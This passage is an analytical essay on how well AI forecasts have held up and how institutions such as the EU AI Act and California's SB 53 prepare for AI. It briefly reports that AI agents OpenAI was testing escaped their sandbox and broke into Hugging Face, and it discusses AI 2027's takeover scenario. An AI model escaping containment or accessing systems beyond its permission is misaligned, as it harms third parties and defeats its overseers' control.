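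The panel's forecast of time horizons went wrong even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam's figure for the same model, about 4 hours, is higher than all three medians.

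The experts had a reasonable basis for their 2026 figure, because growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means a doubling time of seven months, which was METR's long-run rate. The median expert's next forecast, that the horizon wouldn't reach 8 hours until 2030, is harder to defend, since it allows about three years for a little over one doubling. The experts apparently expected the trend to slow abruptly after 2026, but METR's data showed no sign of that.

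The median date for AGI in the same survey is 2050, if it arrives this century. The 2022 tournament offers little support for moving that date earlier because of these errors, since short-term accuracy there was not associated with any particular view of the long term.

### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2030

In 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave 60 percent by 2040, with a quarter of the experts below 30 percent and a quarter above 81 percent. The panel gave 20 percent by 2030, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

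Other forecasters also thought an early solution was unlikely. The researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI was 27 years away from solving problems of this kind. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a 26.5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem before 2030, although *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Problems, in November. Alpöge's guidance might disqualify the second proof on Metaculus, but LEAP's question also counts proofs that AI substantially helped with.

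These results are evidence against the panel. A forecaster who had said 80 percent would have assigned four times as much probability to what happened as the panel, which said 20 percent. A reader who had initially favored the panel over that forecaster by odds of 4 to 1 should now consider them equally credible. The proofs also came years before the deadline, which shifts the odds further against the panel.

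One such outcome still doesn't show that the panel is badly calibrated, because one in five of the events a calibrated panel considers 20 percent likely should happen. The example is also biased, because it was picked from LEAP's many questions for this section because the event happened. A fair test would include every event the panel considered about 20 percent likely. If six or more out of ten independent events happened, that would be strong evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated panel would get that result less than 1 percent of the time. But AI forecasts are rarely independent. If models improve faster than expected, many forecasts will be wrong together, so ten questions may provide only as much evidence as two or three. For the same reason, two problems solved in one autumn don't count as two independent forecasting failures.

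Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. Panelists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate publicity. They had good reasons to be suspicious, but they would have done better to take it seriously, even though a different company solved the problem first.

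### Effects that came late

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had built AlexNet, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 US hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images.

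He was partly right on that narrower point, since within a few years programs matched radiologists at finding particular conditions in test images. Most programs detect only one or a few conditions, though, and many are less accurate in hospitals whose scanners differ from those that produced their training images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. And when scans become faster to read, doctors can order more of them. Hinton's main error was to assume that hospitals using the software would need fewer radiologists. Hospitals did adopt it but still needed more radiologists, and the profession was short of staff by the time a student put off by his advice in 2016 would have qualified.

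Several forecasts for self-driving cars were too optimistic. In 2012 Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to Google's cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car with no steering wheel in ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. By the end of 2024, autonomous vehicles provided less than 0.3 percent of US ride-hailing trips.

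At first, the main obstacle was that the cars weren't capable enough. They could handle most journeys by the mid-2010s, but a car that needs rescuing once a day still needs a driver, and American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for every road death. Since driverless taxis became good enough for some cities, their growth has depended mainly on how quickly companies can get permission and expand. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster says the technology is improving faster than regulators will let it be used, and expects a share of less than 7 percent by 2027. LEAP's median expert expects 20 percent by 2030.

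Brin, Ford and Musk all had something to sell, which may explain some of their optimism. But Hinton had nothing to sell and made much the same kind of mistake, so conflicts of interest can't be the whole explanation.

### AI 2027 and its grades

Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the best-known record of any individual AI forecaster. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that predicted models reasoning in written steps, US restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the praise seems fair. The story was less accurate about social effects. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to become a powerful force,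 but in an exchange on Second Thoughts, a critic quotes a member of the *AI 2027* team acknowledging that it has been less effective than feared.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published a riskier forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo has said it feels more speculative than his 2021 story, because that story mostly continued ordinary trends. The 2021 story's success is therefore only weak evidence for the later parts of *AI 2027*.

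The AI 2027 team has graded its scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It then projected new dates by applying that pace to the whole scenario. AI's takeover of coding and research, which the scenario has beginning about 21 months after publication, would begin after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), in late 2027. The end of the takeover would move from December 2027 to mid-2029.

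That percentage is an average of predictions that varied widely in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, while the scenario predicted 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The AI Futures Project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and it didn't want those to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent. The critic on Second Thoughts objected that AI's speedup of AI research, the quantity most relevant to the story, was only 17 percent of its predicted value. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which at least measures usefulness to customers, had since passed the prediction.

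In August the grade rose to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of that rise may have come about because Lifland and colleagues dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the count. They said their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They also found no sign of the scenario's mid-2026 turning point, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority.

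In November they reported that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That result covers only one quantity, closely related to the one that had been furthest behind in February, and it depends on METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI had caused. The speed-up may have grown a great deal in those nine months, but the swing from far behind to ahead also shows that nobody can yet estimate this kind of quantity well.

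### Whether frequent revision is a fault

The authors' own dates moved as well. Even in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought the events of *AI 2027* would probably take longer than the scenario allowed, and both moved their dates later that year. Then they reversed direction. These are their median dates for an automated coder:

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
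| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November both expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

News reports described the delay as a retreat. A January headline on the Croatian site tportal read *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?"). In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported to business readers that the authors had pushed their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032, in the same month that they moved their dates earlier.

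Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and the authors have published their old dates and their reasons, so anyone can check them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the April change mostly to new measurements of time horizons. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6.3).

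A forecaster who keeps moving in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly, because they could have predicted their next move and made it already. One who swings back and forth is probably reacting too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have shown how to measure this by squaring each change in a forecaster's probability for an event and adding up the squares until the outcome is known. For someone who starts at probability *p* and updates correctly, the total should average *p*(1 − *p*).

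Lifland's latest revision is large by this standard. In August he gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by June 2027. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build, so suppose he gave a 15 percent chance of one by the end of 2027. In November he thought it more likely than not, say 55 percent. The square of that change is 0.16 (0.4²), while the squares of all his revisions should add up to 0.13 on average (0.15 × 0.85). A correct forecaster will sometimes make a revision this big if the evidence is strong enough. But METR's estimate had wide margins of error, so more likely his August probability was too low, his November one is too high, or both.

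Zvi thinks forecasters went wrong in August, and that many were later correcting their failure to update sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026, even though Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5-fold six weeks before METR's study. LEAP's panelists may have had a milder form of the same problem, since their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-level scale over the nine months to spring 2026.

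To judge past forecasts, readers also need to know whether the question has changed. Until August, some AI Futures forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, although their documentation implied the opposite. All of them now assume the fastest progress that is technically feasible. That makes their forecasts clearer but harder to score, because if governments slow AI down, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

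### Do forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate social change?

People often sum up the record by saying that AI improves faster than forecasters expect but changes society more slowly. A survey of 421 people in early 2025 is a good test, because it asked about both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for the end of that year:

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
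| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
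| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The usual summary fits only some of these results. The forecasters were almost exactly right about two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They expected too much public concern, which fits the summary, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. Some of that error came from an outdated starting figure. The true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, so with the correct figure they would have forecast at most $19 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which it did.

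Results depend heavily on who answers. The AI Digest, which ran this survey, recruited mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. They predicted AI's test scores fairly well, while the superforecasters of 2022, most of whom weren't AI specialists, guessed much too low. This suggests that people underestimate test scores mainly when they don't follow AI closely, although the 2022 forecasters also had to predict further ahead.

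The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Researchers lose interest in a test once models have solved it, so surveys cover tests on which models can still improve a lot, and an overly cautious forecaster will repeatedly underestimate progress. Failed forecasts of social change are easier to remember if somebody famous made them, while few people remember the cautious predictions about radiologists that came true.

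A better test of the second half of the summary is now under way. In 2025 LEAP's median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030, and gave a 75 percent chance that the figure would be at least 9 percent. The share was about 4.1 percent in November 2024 and 5.3 percent in August 2026. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will reach about 8 percent at the end of 2030. But the 2024 figure is the midpoint of a range from 1.6 to 6.6 percent, so the share could have grown much faster or not at all. The measure may also miss some of AI's effect, because work that agents do on their own doesn't add to the hours people spend using AI.

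## What would it mean for society to be prepared?

Preparedness is the ability of institutions to use a technology, prevent or limit its harms, and recover from the harms that occur. These abilities don't always go together. For example, a country where everyone banks online can adopt AI assistants quickly, but its people may lose a lot of money to AI-assisted fraud. An institution that is ready only for the most likely forecast isn't well prepared, because forecasters have been wrong about AI by years in both directions.

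### Why institutions fall behind

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn described what he called "cultural lag". He distinguished the material conditions of life, such as machines and factories, from the laws and customs that help people adjust to them. New machines often require new laws, but the laws usually come later, so for a time people live under rules that suited the old conditions.

Ogburn's main example was compensation for injured workers. When most people worked with simple tools, serious accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways made accidents common, but workers still had to sue for compensation. An employer could win by showing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. In the 1900s, insurers in New York paid for only about one in eight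 reported injuries.

Ogburn thought the United States needed automatic compensation for industrial accidents by 1850 to 1870, but most industrial states didn't have it until about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. He applied a later accident rate to the number of men in industrial jobs and estimated that 300,000 of them died in accidents between 1870 and 1910.

Most of the delay was in getting started. Germany had a workers' compensation scheme in 1884. Only five US states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, but 40 of the 48 had them by 1920. Ogburn gave several reasons for slow starts, including that many state legislatures met only every two years and that the workers who suffered the accidents needed the agreement of people who would have to pay for the reform.

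The main objection to Ogburn's idea is that measuring a lag requires a judgement about when the law should have changed. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the concept let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides, and critics attacked it as subjective. Ogburn recognized part of this problem, and warned that many proposed reforms aren't improvements. A delay can also be useful, because it lets lawmakers copy what has worked elsewhere. US states could learn from nearly 30 years of German experience, but the delay left workers who were injured in the meantime worse off.

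### Acting too early or too late

Acting sooner isn't a simple solution, for a reason the technology scholar David Collingridge gave in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but so much depended on cars that they were hard to change.

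Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict the effects of a new technology. He recommended choosing technologies in which people can find mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. Genus and Stirling list his warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

AI has some of these features. The largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars and need huge amounts of power. The software is easier to correct, since a company can withdraw a model from its own service overnight. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

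In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could foresee those of petrol cars. Keeping a technology easy to correct also costs money, and nobody could tell how much to spend on this without some ability to predict.

The forecasting record for AI supports Croy. People who follow AI closely predicted most of 2025's test scores fairly well a year ahead, but were much less accurate about revenue and public concern. A bank could therefore have a year's warning that AI will get better at imitating voices, but not know how many customers the imitations will fool.

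### Whether the law has to keep pace

Legal scholars call a similar difficulty the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the law professor Gary Marchant describes it as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* argues that legal processes are, if anything, slowing down. US agencies, for example, now must complete more analyses and prepare for more lawsuits before issuing a rule. As a result, obsolete rules govern some technologies, and others have no meaningful oversight.

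Outdated rules can stay in place for decades. A 1958 US law banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Research soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't update the law until 1996.

Other scholars think the problem is exaggerated. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that most new technology leaves the law with little catching up to do, since murder is murder whatever the weapon. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, identifies four situations where new technology does cause legal problems:

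- People can do something new that needs its own rules.
- It is unclear whether an existing rule applies.
- An existing rule covers too much or too little.
- The reason for a rule has disappeared. For example, owning land once meant owning all the air above it, which stopped making sense when people began to fly.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology often do harm, because large companies influence the drafting, early rules discourage experiments, and the wording outlives the conditions it was written for. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, dates from the 1980s, when few people used computers. In 2021 the Supreme Court had to reject an interpretation of it that could have made millions of people criminals for breaking computer-use policies. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as fraud, negligence and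 contract law, which courts can apply to new facts as cases arise.

This works best when the victim can find the person responsible and money can make up for the harm. The workplace accidents Ogburn describes are a counterexample to relying on it more widely. Negligence was the kind of general law Dickinson favours, and judges adapted it to industry case by case. But some of their adaptations were defences that left injured workers with nothing, and legislation was needed to solve the problem. Lawsuits would also be a poor response to an engineered pandemic, which could kill many of the victims and cost far more than any defendant could pay. Dickinson accepts that new laws are sometimes sensible, so the disagreement is mostly about how often.

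AI-assisted fraud is a good example for Dickinson's view, because fraud is already illegal whatever tools the criminal uses. But the law does little for victims if the police can't find the criminal, so being prepared for fraud also requires other kinds of protection.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given what AI can do and who has access to it. The alternative is to change what AI does or who can use it, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests or by restricting access. They compare the two approaches to climate policy, where cutting emissions addresses the cause and adaptation reduces the damage from the warming that still happens.

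Bernardi and colleagues want both restrictions on AI and preparation by society, but they expect restrictions to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions can also block good uses. For example, a model that can't answer questions about virology is less helpful to a terrorist, but also to a medical student.

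In their framework, harm follows a chain of steps. Someone develops an AI system, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it in a harmful way. That use causes an initial harm, which then has wider effects. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

Their own example is a deceptive email that gives a criminal access to a company's secrets. The framework applies equally well to a criminal who uses AI to imitate a finance director's voice and phones an employee to request an urgent payment:

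- **Avoidance:** The company can remove staff phone numbers from its website, and phone networks can block suspicious callers. Prosecuting criminals also belongs here, even though it happens after the crime, because the threat of punishment deters others.
- **Defence:** The employee can call the director back on a known number, and the company can require a second person to approve large payments.
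- **Remedy:** The bank can freeze the receiving account and return whatever money is still there, and insurance can cover some of the rest.

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 such calls a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $50,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the measures combine:

| Situation | Calls | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
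| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Avoidance prevents 30% of calls | 700 | 2% | $50,000 | $700,000 |
| Defence also halves the success rate | 700 | 1% | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Remedy also recovers 40% of the money | 700 | 1% | $30,000 | $210,000 |
| Cheaper AI then makes calls ten times as common | 7,000 | 1% | $30,000 | $2,100,000 |

Three moderately effective measures reduce losses by 79 percent. But if AI makes the calls ten times as common, losses rise to more than twice their original level, so adaptation has to keep improving as long as the technology does. The table's estimates are also somewhat optimistic, because the measures may overlap. For example, calling back might mostly stop clumsy frauds, where the bank would have recovered the money anyway.

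The balance between avoidance, defence and remedy depends on the harm. A bank can refund stolen money, but deaths in a pandemic can't be reversed, so preparing for a pandemic relies much more on avoidance and defence, and on restricting the most dangerous capabilities.

### A century in a decade

All of these measures take time to set up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could leave institutions with far too little of it, by producing a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument goes roughly like this:

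1. The amount of research that people do grows by about 4 percent a year.
2. The amount that AI could do grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and models become 10 times as efficient.
3. If these trends continue until AI does as much research as people do, the total will then grow extremely fast.
4. More research produces faster technological progress.
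5. Human decision-making won't speed up nearly as much, so people will have less time to decide about each new development.

The third step is easy to check. If people and AI each do one unit of research this year, the total is two. Next year people do 1.04 units and AI does 25, so the total is about 26, or 13 times this year's total.

What matters most for preparedness is whether institutions speed up as much as technology does. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. But if a law takes three years to pass and technology moves ten times as fast as it does now, the law would take effect after 30 years' worth of change at today's pace. Even if AI advisers helped the legislature work twice as fast, it would still be 15 years' worth.

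MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

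The argument depends more on whether AI can do a researcher's whole job than on the exact growth rate of AI's research capacity. If models became only three times as efficient each year, the amount of research AI could do would still grow 7.5-fold a year, far faster than human research. But a researcher's job includes choosing what to study, which people still mostly do today.

The step from research to technology is the weakest part of the argument. A shortage of experiments could hold back other sciences as it does AI research. If progress grew only with the square root of research effort, tenfold faster progress would need 100 times as much research. At 25-fold growth a year, AI research effort would reach that level about a year and a half after matching that of human researchers, so this bottleneck alone would cause only a short delay. But extra thinking can't shorten a trial that has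 to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be uneven, and expect the biggest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation.

The wave of mathematical results in 2026 fits that prediction. But a proof needs no factory or clinical trial, so these results are weak evidence that progress in medicine or energy will speed up as much. New inventions also take time to spread, which usually gives institutions longer to respond.

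The assumption that institutions stay slow is reasonable but too simple. Most US states passed workers' compensation laws within a decade of the first few, but before that they had ignored the scheme Germany had run since 1884. A tested model is therefore not enough to make governments act. Drafting and testing laws now could still save time, but only once there is enough support to pass them.

### What the readiness indices measure

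Governments that want to know how prepared they are can look up their score on an index. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) released its AI Preparedness Index in June 2024. According to the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, it covers 174 economies as of 2023 and combines official data and surveys compiled by eight institutions. It has four parts, which DigiconAsia describes:

| Part | What it includes |
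| --- | --- |
| Digital infrastructure | internet access and broadband coverage |
| Human capital and labour policies | science and technology education, workforce skills, flexibility of the labour market |
| Innovation and economic integration | research and development, spread of technology, role in global supply chains |
| Regulation and ethics | quality of the legal framework and how easily it adapts |

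Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78, the United States 0.77, China 0.63 and India 0.49, according to NDTV. Most of the top-ranked countries are high-income, but a World Bank article notes that Rwanda, one of the world's poorest countries, does much better than expected. Rwanda has an office for responsible AI and privacy laws that meet international standards.

The IMF index mostly measures how easily a country can adopt AI. The World Bank describes it as measuring readiness "to adopt and integrate AI", and the IMF's announcement, quoted in infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024), calls wealthier economies better equipped "for AI adoption". Its regulation and labour parts are somewhat relevant to harm, because good laws and flexible job markets help people cope with change. But some things that raise a country's score can also expose it to more harm, as when better internet access lets criminals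 reach more people.

The 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, scored 188 governments on how ready they were to use AI in public services, and the United States came first. Its three parts covered government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government part included governance and ethics, but this edition too mainly measured adoption. A high score on either index is good evidence that a country can use AI, but much weaker evidence that its banks could stop a wave of fraud or its hospitals could keep working through a cyberattack.

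### Four tests for an institution

To find out whether an institution could withstand a particular harm, it makes sense to ask whether its staff would notice it, could decide what to do, could act in time, and could recover if all of that failed.

Noticing a problem requires someone to collect the right data. Nobody kept statistics on early industrial accidents in the United States, so Ogburn had to estimate them decades later. A bank that records fraud losses but not how each fraud worked could miss a rise in fraud that uses imitated voices until the losses were large.

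To decide, someone needs the authority to act and enough agreement to use it. Injured workers, for example, knew about workplace accidents but couldn't change the law. An institution can save time by agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger a response, such as a certain number of fraud cases in a month.

Whether a response comes in time depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose an institution takes six months to notice a problem, a year to decide what to do and a year to do it. By the end, a harm that doubles every six months will be 32 times as large (2^5), and one that doubles every four months will be about 180 times as large (2^7.5). Noticing the problem in one month instead of six would reduce these figures to about 18 and 76, and may be much easier than making a legislature or regulator work faster.

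Recovery is the easiest of the four to test directly. A hospital can have one ward work without computers for a day, then see which patients had to wait and which records the staff couldn't find.

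## Are institutions keeping up?

Legislators can pass a law years before it takes effect, and it can be in effect for years before anyone knows whether it works. Institutions in law, security, education and employment are at different stages of this process. Some delays come from slow procedure, and others from a lack of evidence about what helps or from political disagreements that more evidence might not settle.

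### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The EU adopted it in 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The strictest cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. In July 2026 an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed those duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

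| Duty | Original date | Current date | Time since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| Documentation of general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | mostly unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
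| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Over the same years, AI's 50% time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, by METR's estimate in spring 2026. That is a 1,900-fold increase, or about 11 doublings. The high-risk duties still don't apply. The 16-month postponement for hiring and credit is by itself long enough for another 16-fold increase at METR's recent rate of one doubling every four months.

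This comparison is crude, because a law doesn't need to change each time models improve. METR mostly measures programming and similar work, while much of the Act concerns what companies use AI for. A rule that employers must check their hiring software for bias is just as useful whether the software can do work that takes a programmer 30 seconds or 16 hours.

The response to new kinds of AI is a fairer test of speed. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, so legislators added one during the negotiations. Duties for these models began two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. The lag for these models was therefore about three years and eight months, rather than seven years.

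The postponement resulted mainly from slow procedure. Companies need technical standards to know how to comply, and both the standards and some of the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that the Commission denied backing down and said it only wanted the standards and guidelines ready first. American and European technology companies had also lobbied for weaker rules, but lobbying can't be the whole explanation, since the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original date practically impossible to meet.

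The EU can legislate faster when a deadline is close. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted it the following June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU postponed the AI Act's excessive demands without reducing them. The delay may also be too short, because the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 won't have to meet the high-risk duties for that tool unless it later changes the design significantly.

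The Omnibus made other parts of the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The EU's AI Office can now inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is too early to tell whether any of this reduces harm. The Act's oldest bans have applied for less than two years, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

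### California and New York

California acted faster, partly because it settled for a weaker law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and be able to shut their models down in an emergency. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks of using their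 models internally. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November.

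SB 53 hadn't required OpenAI to tell the state anything. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the requirement excludes safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running. A year earlier, Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) had given cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI systems as examples of what companies would have to report, so readers could easily have expected the law to cover more.

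This gap was more a political choice than an oversight. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed that bill, but in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to pass anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That part of the delay was procedural, like the problem Ogburn described of state legislatures meeting only every two years.

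The state's lawsuit relies on older, more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Dickinson's preference for general law looks better here than it did for workplace accidents, because these laws could cover conduct that the specialised one missed. But they work slowly and only after the event, and no court has ruled on the claims. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. It also wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices, which could matter much more than the money. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

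It is also unclear whether companies follow SB 53, according to state lawmakers who spoke to Mission Local. The state won't publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law makes companies disclose their intentions without anyone verifying that they carry them out. Still, employees, journalists and courts can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations.

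California has started to fill these gaps. In September Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, and auditors don't have to register until 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). On 18 September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also directed state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to require outside evaluators, a kill switch and reports of a wider range of incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Some of these measures were in the bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

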